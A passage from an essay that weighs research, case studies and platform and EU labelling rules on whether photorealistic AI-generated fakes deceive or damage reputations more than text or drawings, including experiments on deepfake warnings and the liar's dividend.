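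$$\frac{P(E \mid V)}{P(\text{not } E \mid V)} = \frac{P(V \mid E)}{P(V \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the probability that such a video would turn up if the event happened, divided by the probability that it would turn up if the event didn't. When fakes are easy to make, the bottom number increases. The table uses invented figures for a viewer who initially thought the event had a 10% chance of being real.

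| What the viewer sees | Chance of seeing it if the event happened | Chance of seeing it if it didn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, when fakes are hard to make | 50% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Video, when fakes are easy to make | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Drawing | 50% | 25% | 18% |

In the second row, the viewer learns less from every video, including genuine ones. *Real Fakes*, which discusses Fallis's account, argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge in this way without interfering with true belief. Someone may correctly believe what a genuine video shows and still have poor grounds for believing it.

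The table also suggests that photographic fakes become somewhat less convincing as they become common, at least to viewers who notice how common they are. Losing trust in recordings therefore partly protects viewers from deception, so we can't simply add the two together as separate harms of realism. Deception is worst when fakes are already as easy to make as in the second row but most viewers still react as in the first.

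Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks Rini starts from a mistaken view of photography. On this view, people who trust a photograph have always relied on the practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures as well as on the camera, and professionals in that practice punish those who cheat. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who argues that digital editing caused no catastrophe because manipulating photos in news and forensic work is unprofessional and gets people into trouble. We trust thermometers in much the same way, by relying on the people who design and maintain them. If that is right, a deceptive deepfake breaks the rules as older abuses did, and the remedy is mostly to enforce them. Habgood-Coote adds that different witnesses can check one another, so losing video as an independent check might be less of a disaster than Rini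 expects.

In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) disagrees with both Fallis and Rini, denying that deepfakes necessarily make all videos less trustworthy and that recordings are the only backstop for testimony. The first point fits the formula, because a viewer can use a different bottom number for each source. If there are many fakes on TikTok, a viewer has reason to doubt an anonymous clip there, but little reason to doubt footage from a broadcaster that checks its material.

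Habgood-Coote's theory fits newsrooms and courts, where somebody can lose a job over a fake. It is less reassuring about anonymous social media accounts, which have no professional reputation to lose and can imitate the newsrooms that do. Still, it gives a better explanation than Rini's of why trust in photographs survived Photoshop. All these philosophers accept that people treat recordings as good evidence today, but they disagree about why and about how easily fakes could change that.

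### Fake videos against the same lie in text

If fakes gain credibility by looking like recordings, people should believe a fake video more than a written version of the same story. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using deepfakes they made with industry partners and a professional actor. They ran two survey experiments in autumn 2020 with a representative sample of 5,724 Americans, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from Lucas's university, WashU.

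In the first experiment, people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing extra. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. An earlier version of the paper, which Nieman Lab covered, gave 47% for video and 43% for text, also a small difference.

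This result can rule out a big advantage for video but not a small one. If the researchers split participants about equally among the six kinds of feed, each group had about 950 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was four to five percentage points. The study could easily have missed a three-point advantage, which would matter for a video with millions of viewers.

People do give some weight to video itself. In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) showed 7,609 Americans political messages either as video clips or as detailed written descriptions of the clips. People were more likely to believe that an event had occurred when they saw the video, but the effect on their attitudes and intentions was much smaller. In an earlier experiment with three false news stories, people found the video versions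 more credible than the same stories as text or read aloud.

These findings may differ because the videos were made differently. Wittenberg and colleagues used existing clips instead of synthesising new ones, so the faces and voices gave viewers no reason for suspicion. Barari and colleagues used deepfakes from 2020. If visible flaws in those deepfakes cancelled out video's advantage, better generators should restore it. But the comparison texts also differed, and a headline in a news feed has more of the standing of a news report than a written description of a clip does. We can't tell from these two experiments which difference mattered more.

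Matthew Groh and colleagues found that people could often spot older fakes. They showed people real and fabricated political speeches and asked which were real. People were right 57% of the time with text alone, 66% with subtitled video and 82% with video and sound, according to The Next Web's *Deepfakes study finds doctored text is more deceptive than phony video*. They relied more on how somebody spoke than on what they said. In this case, more realism made lies easier to catch, the opposite of what the argument from evidence predicts. The researchers warned that the danger might be a single, highly polished deepfake rather than the average one.

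People had much more trouble spotting a polished deepfake. For *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,093 people in the UK. One group watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and another watched four genuine clips and a well-known deepfake of him by the visual effects artist Chris Ume. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes, so the deepfake raised no extra suspicion.

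A third group watched the same clips as the second after a warning that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and no other clip. Nearly half selected more than one clip and so could not count as correct. Among those who selected just one, roughly four in ten must have chosen the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing among five clips. After a warning, then, people could detect the deepfake better than chance, but far from reliably.

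These experiments all used tools that are now outdated, so they're better evidence about how people judge fakes than about how good today's fakes are. Newer findings are mixed. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes an Irish experiment in which deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the targeted politicians, but were not consistently more effective than the same misinformation in plain text. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate*, likewise write that deepfakes may be no more persuasive than text disinformation, and call the evidence on persuasiveness scarce.

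*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) reports on the largest recent review, by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a consortium of researchers. The review covers 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants and concludes that text is the most immediate and persuasive risk from generative AI. People now judge deepfakes less credible than they did a few years ago, but they often find false machine-written text more believable than the truth.

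This is serious evidence against making photorealism the centre of policy, but research takes years and the generators change within months, a weakness that Valenzuela and Herasimenka partly acknowledge. Their examples of fakes that no longer fool anyone are seven-fingered hands and "Shrimp Jesus", which are far from the best that a generator can produce in 2026. Pavão's volunteers did little better than guessing when the Midjourney images were well chosen. Trust in deepfakes may also have fallen because trust in all video has fallen, in which case viewers have become more suspicious but no better at telling real video from fake.

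The content of a fake made a much larger difference than the medium. In their second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same people to find the deepfakes in a feed of eight news clips. Only 21% correctly identified a short fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted a fake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election. The clips also differed in setting and quality, so plausibility can't explain the whole 68-point gap, but the gap is many times larger than any between video and text in the first experiment. The effect of plausibility also limits the harm fakes can do, since the most believable ones tend to show things that nobody would find scandalous.

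### When people act on a fake

Believing a fake harms other people only once the believer acts on it, even if only by sharing it. In early March 2026, days after the first Israeli and US strikes on Iran, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a video that showed missiles hitting Tel Aviv, buildings collapsing and infrastructure burning. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that the video was AI-generated, that hundreds of accounts shared it and that tens of thousands of people watched it.

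This case supports the argument from evidence better than the experiments do. Araud, a former diplomat, knew the region and had a reputation to protect, so he would hardly have shared a drawing of burning towers as news. If he had read an unsigned sentence about the destruction of Tel Aviv, he would probably have looked for a second source. The video seemed to make the source unimportant, which is what Rini means by perceptual rather than testimonial evidence. Once Araud shared it, his followers had his word as well as the video. But the claim was also easier to believe because people expected Iran to retaliate. A false report of a devastated city could plausibly cause panic or calls for revenge, but the account doesn't show that anyone did more than watch and share the video.

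The fake protest videos that spread in Europe this year concern a different kind of belief, about how many people share a political view. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) reported in September that many had appeared on TikTok. According to Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*, a German fact-check that summarises the investigation, the cases came from Germany, France, Italy, Ireland, Portugal and the UK, and some had over 300,000 views. A typical clip shows a crowd with flags, a reporter with a real broadcaster's microphone, and vague anger about the state of the country, then ends with a request for comments.

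Similar videos circulated on Facebook. Full Fact's *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026) describes one captioned "Do you stand with this massive crowd?", in which some of the protesters appear from nowhere. Full Fact's *AI-generated video of people marching in London shared online* (2026) describes another, supposedly showing thousands of people marching through the capital, in which a police officer merges into a marcher. Both videos contained Google's invisible watermark for AI-made content.

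A photographic look probably matters a good deal for this kind of lie. A video of a packed street seems to let viewers judge the size of the crowd for themselves, while a cartoon shows them only what the cartoonist wants them to think. Someone who believes that thousands are already marching may feel safer about joining, or more afraid of the marchers. But these clips also gain credibility by imitating television news. One of the Portuguese videos combined the microphone of the public broadcaster RTP with on-screen graphics in the style of its rival SIC. It also showed a building where the river Tagus flows. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) lists fake news captions among the standard features of the British videos, along with arrows pointing at the "like" and "share" buttons.

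We don't know how many viewers these videos convinced. Faktenfackel reports that commenters called on far-right parties to intervene on issues such as migration, which suggests that some took the protests seriously. But people may also comment because they agree with the slogan and don't much care whether the march took place. View counts are even weaker evidence of belief. Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) traced thousands of AI videos of protests about Iran, Venezuela and Palestine, with more than 89 million views in total, to people who wanted to sell the accounts or collect payments from TikTok. They needed attention, whether or not viewers believed the videos. Genuine protests also took place in Europe in September, including some against the far-right party AfD in Germany, so a viewer who believed in a fake march could still have been right about the public mood.

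Some deceptive videos mislead viewers about the speaker rather than about an event. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' make up large network of German political videos* (2026) reported that researchers had found 47 YouTube channels on which artificial presenters discussed wars and German politics, with more than 7.5 million views. Viewers may wrongly believe that a person with relevant knowledge is speaking, and a realistic face also makes this mistake more likely.

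The link between belief and harm is clearest in fraud, which works only if the victim acts on the false claim. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million to fraudsters. According to the Hong Kong police, the employee had suspected that a message from the supposed finance chief was a scam, but stopped worrying after a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues. This is only one case, and a call with several apparent colleagues adds social pressure as well as realism, but cartoon figures could not have passed for those colleagues.

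Realistic fraud doesn't need pictures, though. In January 2024, according to WashU, 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and encouraged them to skip the state's primary. A rule about photorealistic images would not have covered the call. In both cases, the victim seems to recognise a particular person, and a voice can create that impression as well as a face can.

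These cases suggest how the experiments and the worrying anecdotes can both be right. A survey measures how people respond on average to a typical fake, usually about a politician they already have an opinion about. The deepfake of Warren made people's attitudes to her only slightly worse than the text and audio did, and not significantly worse than an ordinary attack advertisement. A fraudster or wartime propagandist, however, chooses the moment and sometimes the victim, and needs to succeed only once. As Sorell argues, mass manipulation by deepfake depends on good timing and on reaching enough people in a scattered audience, so most attempts may well fail while a few do real damage.

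### What a drawing can borrow

None of the experiments above compares a photographic fake with a drawing of the same event, so none measures *D* directly. The closest comparison is between the Warren deepfake and a skit in which an impersonator acted out the scandal without a digital disguise. In the early version of the paper, the skit deceived 30% of viewers and the deepfake deceived 47%, so making the performance look like a recording of Warren herself added 17 percentage points.

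Those 17 points are probably a poor estimate for drawings. Like a cartoon, the skit was plainly not a recording, but neither was the written version, which deceived 43%. The skit probably deceived fewer people because it looked like comedy. People seem to have judged whether somebody was seriously claiming that the scandal had happened, and both the text and the deepfake appeared to be serious claims.

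A caricature on a humour page resembles the skit, because most viewers will take it as a joke or an opinion. An illustration next to a news report, such as Remington's picture of the ship search, resembles the text. By this rough analogy, the photographic version of a false claim might gain from almost nothing to about 17 points over the drawn one, depending on how seriously people take the drawing. The analogy is based on one scandal and one candidate, so the upper figure is only a guess.

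Habgood-Coote notes that if trust in photographs depends on social practices, then photographs and hand-drawn pictures need not differ in kind, because a well-regulated practice can also produce drawings. For example, where judges ban cameras from court, newspapers print an artist's sketch as a record of who sat where and how the defendant looked, and readers reasonably accept it. Someone could fake such a sketch, and a rule that applied only to photorealistic images would not cover it. Nor would it cover the fake documents and news pages made with GPT-Image-2 that people found credible.

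The fourth premise is therefore too strong. A drawing can gain credibility from whoever seems to vouch for it, but it can't easily persuade people who don't know where it came from, and a great many pictures reach people online without a known source. A realistic video from an unknown account can still seem to be evidence on its own, which is the best reason to think that photorealism helps deceive people.

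### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Once people know that anyone can fake a video, someone embarrassed by a genuine video can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the "liar's dividend". Doubts about a genuine recording can be dangerous even when nobody is lying. In late 2018 Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents thought he had died and the army was using a deepfake to stay in power. The video was probably genuine, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

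Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, found evidence across several studies that politicians can gain public support, and not only from their own party's supporters, by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. But calling a video a deepfake was less believable than dismissing a written report. This supports the premise that people treat recordings as special evidence, since otherwise both denials should have worked about equally well. The finding dates from May 2024, before products such as Sora 2 let the general public make convincing videos, so the gap may have narrowed since.

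People also dismiss genuine videos without any prompting from a politician, especially when the video is awkward for their own side. When Barari and colleagues showed people real leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president, 50% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic, according to WashU. The gap reversed for a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, which 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats believed. Party loyalty affected judgments of the genuine clips more than judgments of the deepfakes.

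General warnings can make this worse. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues in which a general warning about deepfakes made people disbelieve the videos that came with it, whether they were real or fake. Lewis and colleagues also offer a simple model of why suspicion is costly. Let π be the share of fakes among the videos that somebody watches, *f* the chance that this person recognises a fake, and *t* the chance that they recognise a genuine video as genuine. The chance that a video really is fake, given that the person thinks so, is then

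$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{judged fake}) = \frac{f\pi}{f\pi + (1-t)(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose someone catches 60% of fakes and correctly accepts 80% of genuine videos, which would be quite good. If half of all videos are fake, 75% of the videos this person rejects are fake. If only 5% are fake, the figure falls to about 14%. So if the public becomes suspicious while fakes are still rare, most of the videos it rejects will be genuine.

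It is harder to establish whether this has already damaged trust in general. Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake in which Obama appears to insult Trump, some without the ending that reveals the trick. They didn't find that the deceptive versions misled people, but many were left uncertain whether the video was true, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. The deepfake was old and rather obvious, so we can't infer from the study how large the effect is now.

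Photorealism clearly matters to the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real evidence as fake, but this is a poor argument for restricting any single picture. A liar only needs people to know that convincing fakes exist, and they already do. If one company stopped its generator from producing photorealistic images, it might prevent some deceptions, but a politician caught on camera could still claim that the footage came from another company's generator.

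## Influence on viewers who know the image is fake, and the limits of labels

In several experiments, people who had read a clear warning that a video was fake still thought worse of the person in it, and so did people who found a fake unconvincing without any warning. Labelling, the usual remedy for realistic fakes, assumes instead that most of the harm disappears once viewers know the video isn't a recording. If that were true, platforms could leave such videos online with a label and do little harm. Bayes' rule supports the assumption as far as beliefs are concerned, since a video that someone knows to be fake is no evidence either way.

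### Disclosure rules on platforms and in the EU

YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic synthetic content since 2024. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* defined this as content that a viewer "could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". It exempted anything animated or "clearly unrealistic", such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world. An older version of YouTube's help page, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, required creators to disclose a realistic depiction of a missile fired toward a real city, but not an AI-generated animation of a missile.

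YouTube's current help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, asks creators to disclose "photorealistic" content. But it exempts a video of someone riding a unicorn, even if the video looks exactly like camera footage, presumably because nobody would believe it. In practice, creators have to disclose a scene only if it both looks like a recording and shows something that could have happened.

In May 2026 YouTube made its AI labels for photorealistic content more prominent, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The labels now appear directly below long videos and on top of the picture in Shorts, its short-video format. YouTube also began adding labels automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't disclosed. For animated or unrealistic videos, viewers have to expand the description to find any disclosure. A label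 alone doesn't affect whether YouTube recommends a video or lets it earn money, so it can reduce harm only by changing what viewers think or do. YouTube's general content rules apply to all videos, and an animated one can break them even if its creator had nothing to disclose.

Meta and TikTok set similar thresholds in their own rules. In its 2023 guidelines, TikTok asked users to disclose synthetic media that showed realistic scenes, and in February 2024 Meta said it would require users to disclose photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio.

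The EU's AI Act now requires organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear to be "authentic or truthful". If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the Act only requires disclosure that the work contains such material, and this disclosure can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work for the audience.

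This lighter duty matters for satire that looks like footage. An ordinary cartoon doesn't appear authentic, so it falls outside the definition. The word "truthful" leaves some room to argue that the definition covers a fake courtroom sketch.

Since the duty took effect on 2 August 2026, companies have had to label "content that looks authentic but is not" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June with practical steps for complying. A law firm's summary, Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), lists deception and the erosion of trust in public information among the risks that the code addresses. Neither risk covers a viewer who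 knows that a video is fake but still thinks worse of the person in it.

### Fake confessions with a warning attached

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) looked for such viewers in three experiments. They preregistered all three, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a hidden camera seems to catch John Carter, an invented local official, admitting in a bar that he took a bribe. To make the deepfake, the researchers filmed one actor and replaced his face with another's.

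Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake confession.

In Experiment 1, a control group of 100 participants watched a genuine recording of the scene in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. The other 75 watched the deepfake after reading that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The average guilt rating was −0.40 in the control group and 0.87 in the warned group. The warned group also thought Carter less suitable for a public position. But nobody watched the deepfake without a warning, so the experiment couldn't show how much the warning had helped.

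Experiment 2 filled this gap with 275 people in seven groups. Some read the same specific warning, while others read a generic one saying only that deepfakes exist. The last column of the table gives the share of people who said they thought Carter was guilty because of what they had seen in the video.

| Video | Warning | Mean guilt rating | Mean rating that the video is a deepfake | Thought Carter guilty because of the video |
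|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Generic | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 0.33 | 89.7% |
| Genuine | Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 | 82.1% |
| Genuine | Specific | 1.29 | 0.97 | 65.8% |
| Genuine, with the confession covered by noise | None | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control group. With the specific warning, it still raised the rating by 0.91 points. The share of the effect that survived the warning is therefore

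$$\frac{0.62 - (-0.29)}{2.14 - (-0.29)} = \frac{0.91}{2.43} \approx 37\%$$

This estimate is rough because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. Even if we treat the 2.43 as exact, the surviving share could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to two-thirds.

The generic warning lowered the guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one did, but people who read it were no more likely to think that the video was fake. It also lowered the ratings for the genuine confession. It seems to have made people warier of video in general, so Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using such warnings.

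For Experiment 3, the researchers used generative AI to make a video of an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing that she had eaten meat. They showed the deepfake or a genuine version to 223 people in the UK. Of those who saw the deepfake without a warning, 87.5% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56.0% of those who read the specific warning. This experiment had no control group, so we don't know how many people would have suspected her anyway.

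### Doubts about the label and about the task

The most surprising result is that about half of the people who thought a video was fake still relied on it. In Experiment 1, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning said they thought the video was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as the whole warned group's, and 28 of them still gave what the video showed as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. In Experiment 3, 15 of the 30 people who thought the influencer's video was fake still relied on it.

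But these people may not all have been certain. The researchers seem to have counted anyone who answered at least "maybe yes" to the question about fakeness. If someone thinks a video is probably fake, it is reasonable for them to become slightly more suspicious of Carter, because the confession might still be genuine. Suppose a genuine confession would settle the matter. Let *p* be the viewer's estimate of the chance of guilt before watching, and *q* the chance the viewer gives to the video being fake. Afterwards the viewer should believe

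$$P(\text{guilty}) = qp + (1 - q)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 40%. A viewer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the video is fake should end up at 97%, a rise of 57 points. A viewer who has read the warning and thinks the chance is 80% should end up at 52%, a rise of 12 points. About a fifth of the effect therefore remains after the warning, even though neither viewer has made a mistake. This could explain some of the 37% in Experiment 2, but we can't tell how much from the experiment.

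The participants' written explanations suggest that many of them relied on more than the warning. Of the 52 people in Experiment 1 who thought the video was fake, 32 mentioned something about the video itself, such as visual flaws, and only 22 mentioned the warning. If people check a label against their own impression of the video, labels may become less convincing as the fakes improve.

Clark and Lewandowsky also point out a problem with the task. Carter doesn't exist, so participants were judging a fictional man from a fake video within a fictional story. People who watch a crime film will agree that the villain is guilty, although they know that nobody committed a crime. Some participants may have answered the question about Carter in the same way. None of their written explanations suggested this, but people don't always state such assumptions, and the researchers say they cannot rule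 it out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, found the same pattern in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake podcast interview in which a supposed witness names a local politician as the driver. In both experiments, a warning reduced the video's effect on how guilty participants rated the politician, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had only read the briefing.

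The researchers also tried to make the witness less believable, to see whether the warning would then work better. In the first experiment, they gave her an Indian accent in one version, expecting bias against foreign accents to lower her credibility, but the British participants believed this version more. The researchers suggest that artificial speech may be easier to notice in a familiar accent.

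In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced her either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. People trusted the publicity seeker less, but the warning made less difference for her than for the doctor. Even together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect that the respected doctor had without a warning.

With so many participants, chance is no longer a likely explanation for the surviving influence. The other doubts remain, because Whittaker is fictional too and the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false". People in the control group also had little reason to suspect Whittaker, because the briefing mentioned him only as a politician who had complained about the road. Perhaps any accusation would have made them suspect him, whether it came in a video or in a single typed sentence.

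Spearing and colleagues partly attribute their result to continued influence, a long-studied effect in which information keeps affecting people's judgement after they learn it is false. One theory is that people want a complete account of an event. If a correction removes the culprit and offers nobody else, they may go back to the false version because it at least explains what happened. A false account can do this whether or not it looks like a photograph.

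### Politicians damaged by videos that few people believed

Experiments with real politicians avoid the problem of the fictional suspect. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, *Communication Research*, 2026) followed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands over a week in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake made the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one made the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appear to give an extreme speech against immigration.

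Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that people in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos. Their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell, especially among the politicians' earlier supporters. Fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, and a general warning with tips for spotting false news had almost no effect. However, the Pelosi video didn't make Americans more sympathetic to the riot, and the negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week.

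A week is long enough to matter just before an election, and the American participants who saw the video twice thought even worse of Pelosi. Outside an experiment, a popular fake may reach the same person many times. But Pelosi and Buma would also have a chance to respond, and other news would soon turn people's attention elsewhere. The fading is therefore good evidence that one viewing does little lasting damage, but weaker evidence about the effects of a sustained campaign.

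People can also pick up a false belief from a video they find unconvincing. In *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025), 802 Austrians each watched one of four versions of an interview with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One version was genuine and had an accurate caption. The other three had a caption that falsely claimed she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The first used the genuine video, the second a "cheapfake" that added audio from another interview, and the third a deepfake in which a voice imitator spoke the false message.

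On a seven-point scale, people rated the deepfake about one point less credible than the genuine video. They still agreed more strongly that von der Leyen preferred Christian refugees, and rated her integrity lower.

| Version | Agreement that she prefers Christian refugees (1–7) | Rating of her integrity (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine video, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine video, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
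| Cheapfake, false caption | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The average viewer of the deepfake moved from mild disagreement to the middle of the scale, so few can have been fully convinced. Weikmann and colleagues also looked for signs that the fakes caused the false belief by seeming credible and found none.

The effect of the fake footage itself is less clear. People who saw the genuine video with the false caption did not differ significantly from the deepfake group in either the false belief or their view of her integrity, so the caption may have caused much of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they measured the false belief with a single question, which was similar to an earlier one about the post's content.

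In an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries as the Pelosi and Buma study, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) compared a plausible deepfake of a prominent Democrat with implausible ones. People found the plausible one much more credible, but the implausible ones damaged the politician's standing more. Viewers may be reacting to how bad the statement is as well as how likely it seems. Even a slight suspicion that a politician said something monstrous may do more damage than a strong belief that they said something mildly foolish.

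Corrections worked better in Dan (2025), *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, which tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the innocent politician and in some cases eliminated it. Weikmann and colleagues describe Dan's politician as fictitious, which may explain the difference from the study of Pelosi and Buma. People who know a politician only from a fake scandal have no other reason to dislike him once a fact-check convinces them that the scandal was fake.

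Dan also found that the fake videos did substantial damage, while text-only versions did not. This suggests that seeing a scandal can matter for someone's reputation, but it is hard to reconcile with the experiment on Elizabeth Warren by Barari, Lucas and Munger, in which video had little advantage over text. In Dan's study, videos made with simple editing did as much damage as the deepfakes. A camera recording with misleading cuts looks at least as photographic as a deepfake, so this comparison isn't evidence about drawings.

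### Labels change beliefs more than sharing

Most labels on social media are much less forceful than the warnings in these experiments. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds before the video began. A typical platform label is a short line of text near the picture, and many people don't read it.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested labels of this kind on 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts had no label, and others had one of several labels in a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

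Every label reduced belief, but not by much. In the first experiment, a label that only identified the image as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th. A label that called the image manipulated lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label stating that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

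In both experiments, the plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people share things for many reasons, including entertainment, so changing their beliefs may not change what they share. The experiments measured intended rather than actual sharing, and some participants said they had missed the label at first. Both experiments date from late 2023, when fewer people were familiar with generative AI.

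For mobilisation, labels' weak effect on sharing may matter more than their effect on belief. People who share an insulting video because they enjoy seeing an opponent humiliated don't need to think it's genuine. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* describes an analysis of a database of political deepfakes, with a focus on the 2024 US presidential election. Most of the deepfakes were not meant to mislead viewers. Some mocked politicians with absurd humour, and many were meant to make a candidate look better. A label can help viewers who misunderstand such a video, but it won't change much for those who already know it's fake.

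Clark and Lewandowsky think regulators should consider removing or banning deepfakes, because flagging them is not enough. Their results support this for fakes that would seriously harm someone, but not for deepfakes in general. For example, a labelled deepfake of a politician juggling oranges harms nobody, even if some viewers still think the politician can juggle.

A mistake also does more harm when a platform removes a video than when it labels one. In Experiment 2, wrongly labelling the genuine confession as a deepfake lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29, but most people who saw the mislabelled video still thought Carter guilty because of it. If a platform had removed the confession instead, they would have had no evidence.

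### Whether a labelled cartoon would do the same

These experiments are good evidence that a fake can damage someone's reputation even if viewers don't think it's authentic, but they are not evidence that a cartoon would, because the fake confessions, accusations and speeches all looked like camera footage. To find out, we would need to measure *D*, the difference in harm between the photographic and the drawn version, among viewers who know that both are synthetic. The experiments on warnings give some idea of the harm from labelled footage, since they compare it with seeing no accusation, but none of them measured the harm from a drawing.

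How much influence we should expect a drawing to have depends on why labelled footage still influences people. Some viewers may suspect that the label is wrong. A cartoon wouldn't raise this doubt, because viewers can see that it isn't a recording, although they may still wonder whether the story behind it is true. If doubt about the label were the whole explanation, *D* would be positive, but only because viewers didn't fully know that the footage was fake.

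Footage might also influence people more than a cartoon because of how they remember it. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that people may remember seeing and hearing von der Leyen make the statement but forget their doubts about the source. They cite earlier research in which even badly doctored photographs distorted people's memories. A cartoon of von der Leyen saying the same words would probably be harder to confuse with a memory of her actually saying them. But Weikmann and colleagues also note that people form beliefs from television dramas they know to be fictional, so a scene can influence viewers who know it isn't real.

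If a fake image keeps influencing viewers mainly because they need to complete a story, its style should matter least. A cartoon of Whittaker driving away from the accident would supply a culprit just as well as the deepfake did. A cartoon may also work as well as a deepfake if the influence comes from people associating a politician with something disgusting or extreme.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could show different groups the same false accusation as realistic footage, an animation or text, each with the same statement that it is false, and compare each group with a control. If only the footage had a lasting effect, there would be a good case for stricter rules on photorealistic fakes, even labeled ones. If all three versions did, photorealism would matter mainly because it can deceive people.

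YouTube's exemption for obvious animation makes sense even if a cartoon can harm someone, because an "AI-generated" label would add little to what viewers can already see. A platform would have to deal with that harm through its content rules, such as those against harassment, and it would need the same rules for a deepfake whose label everyone has read.

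## Cartoons as hate speech in history and in court

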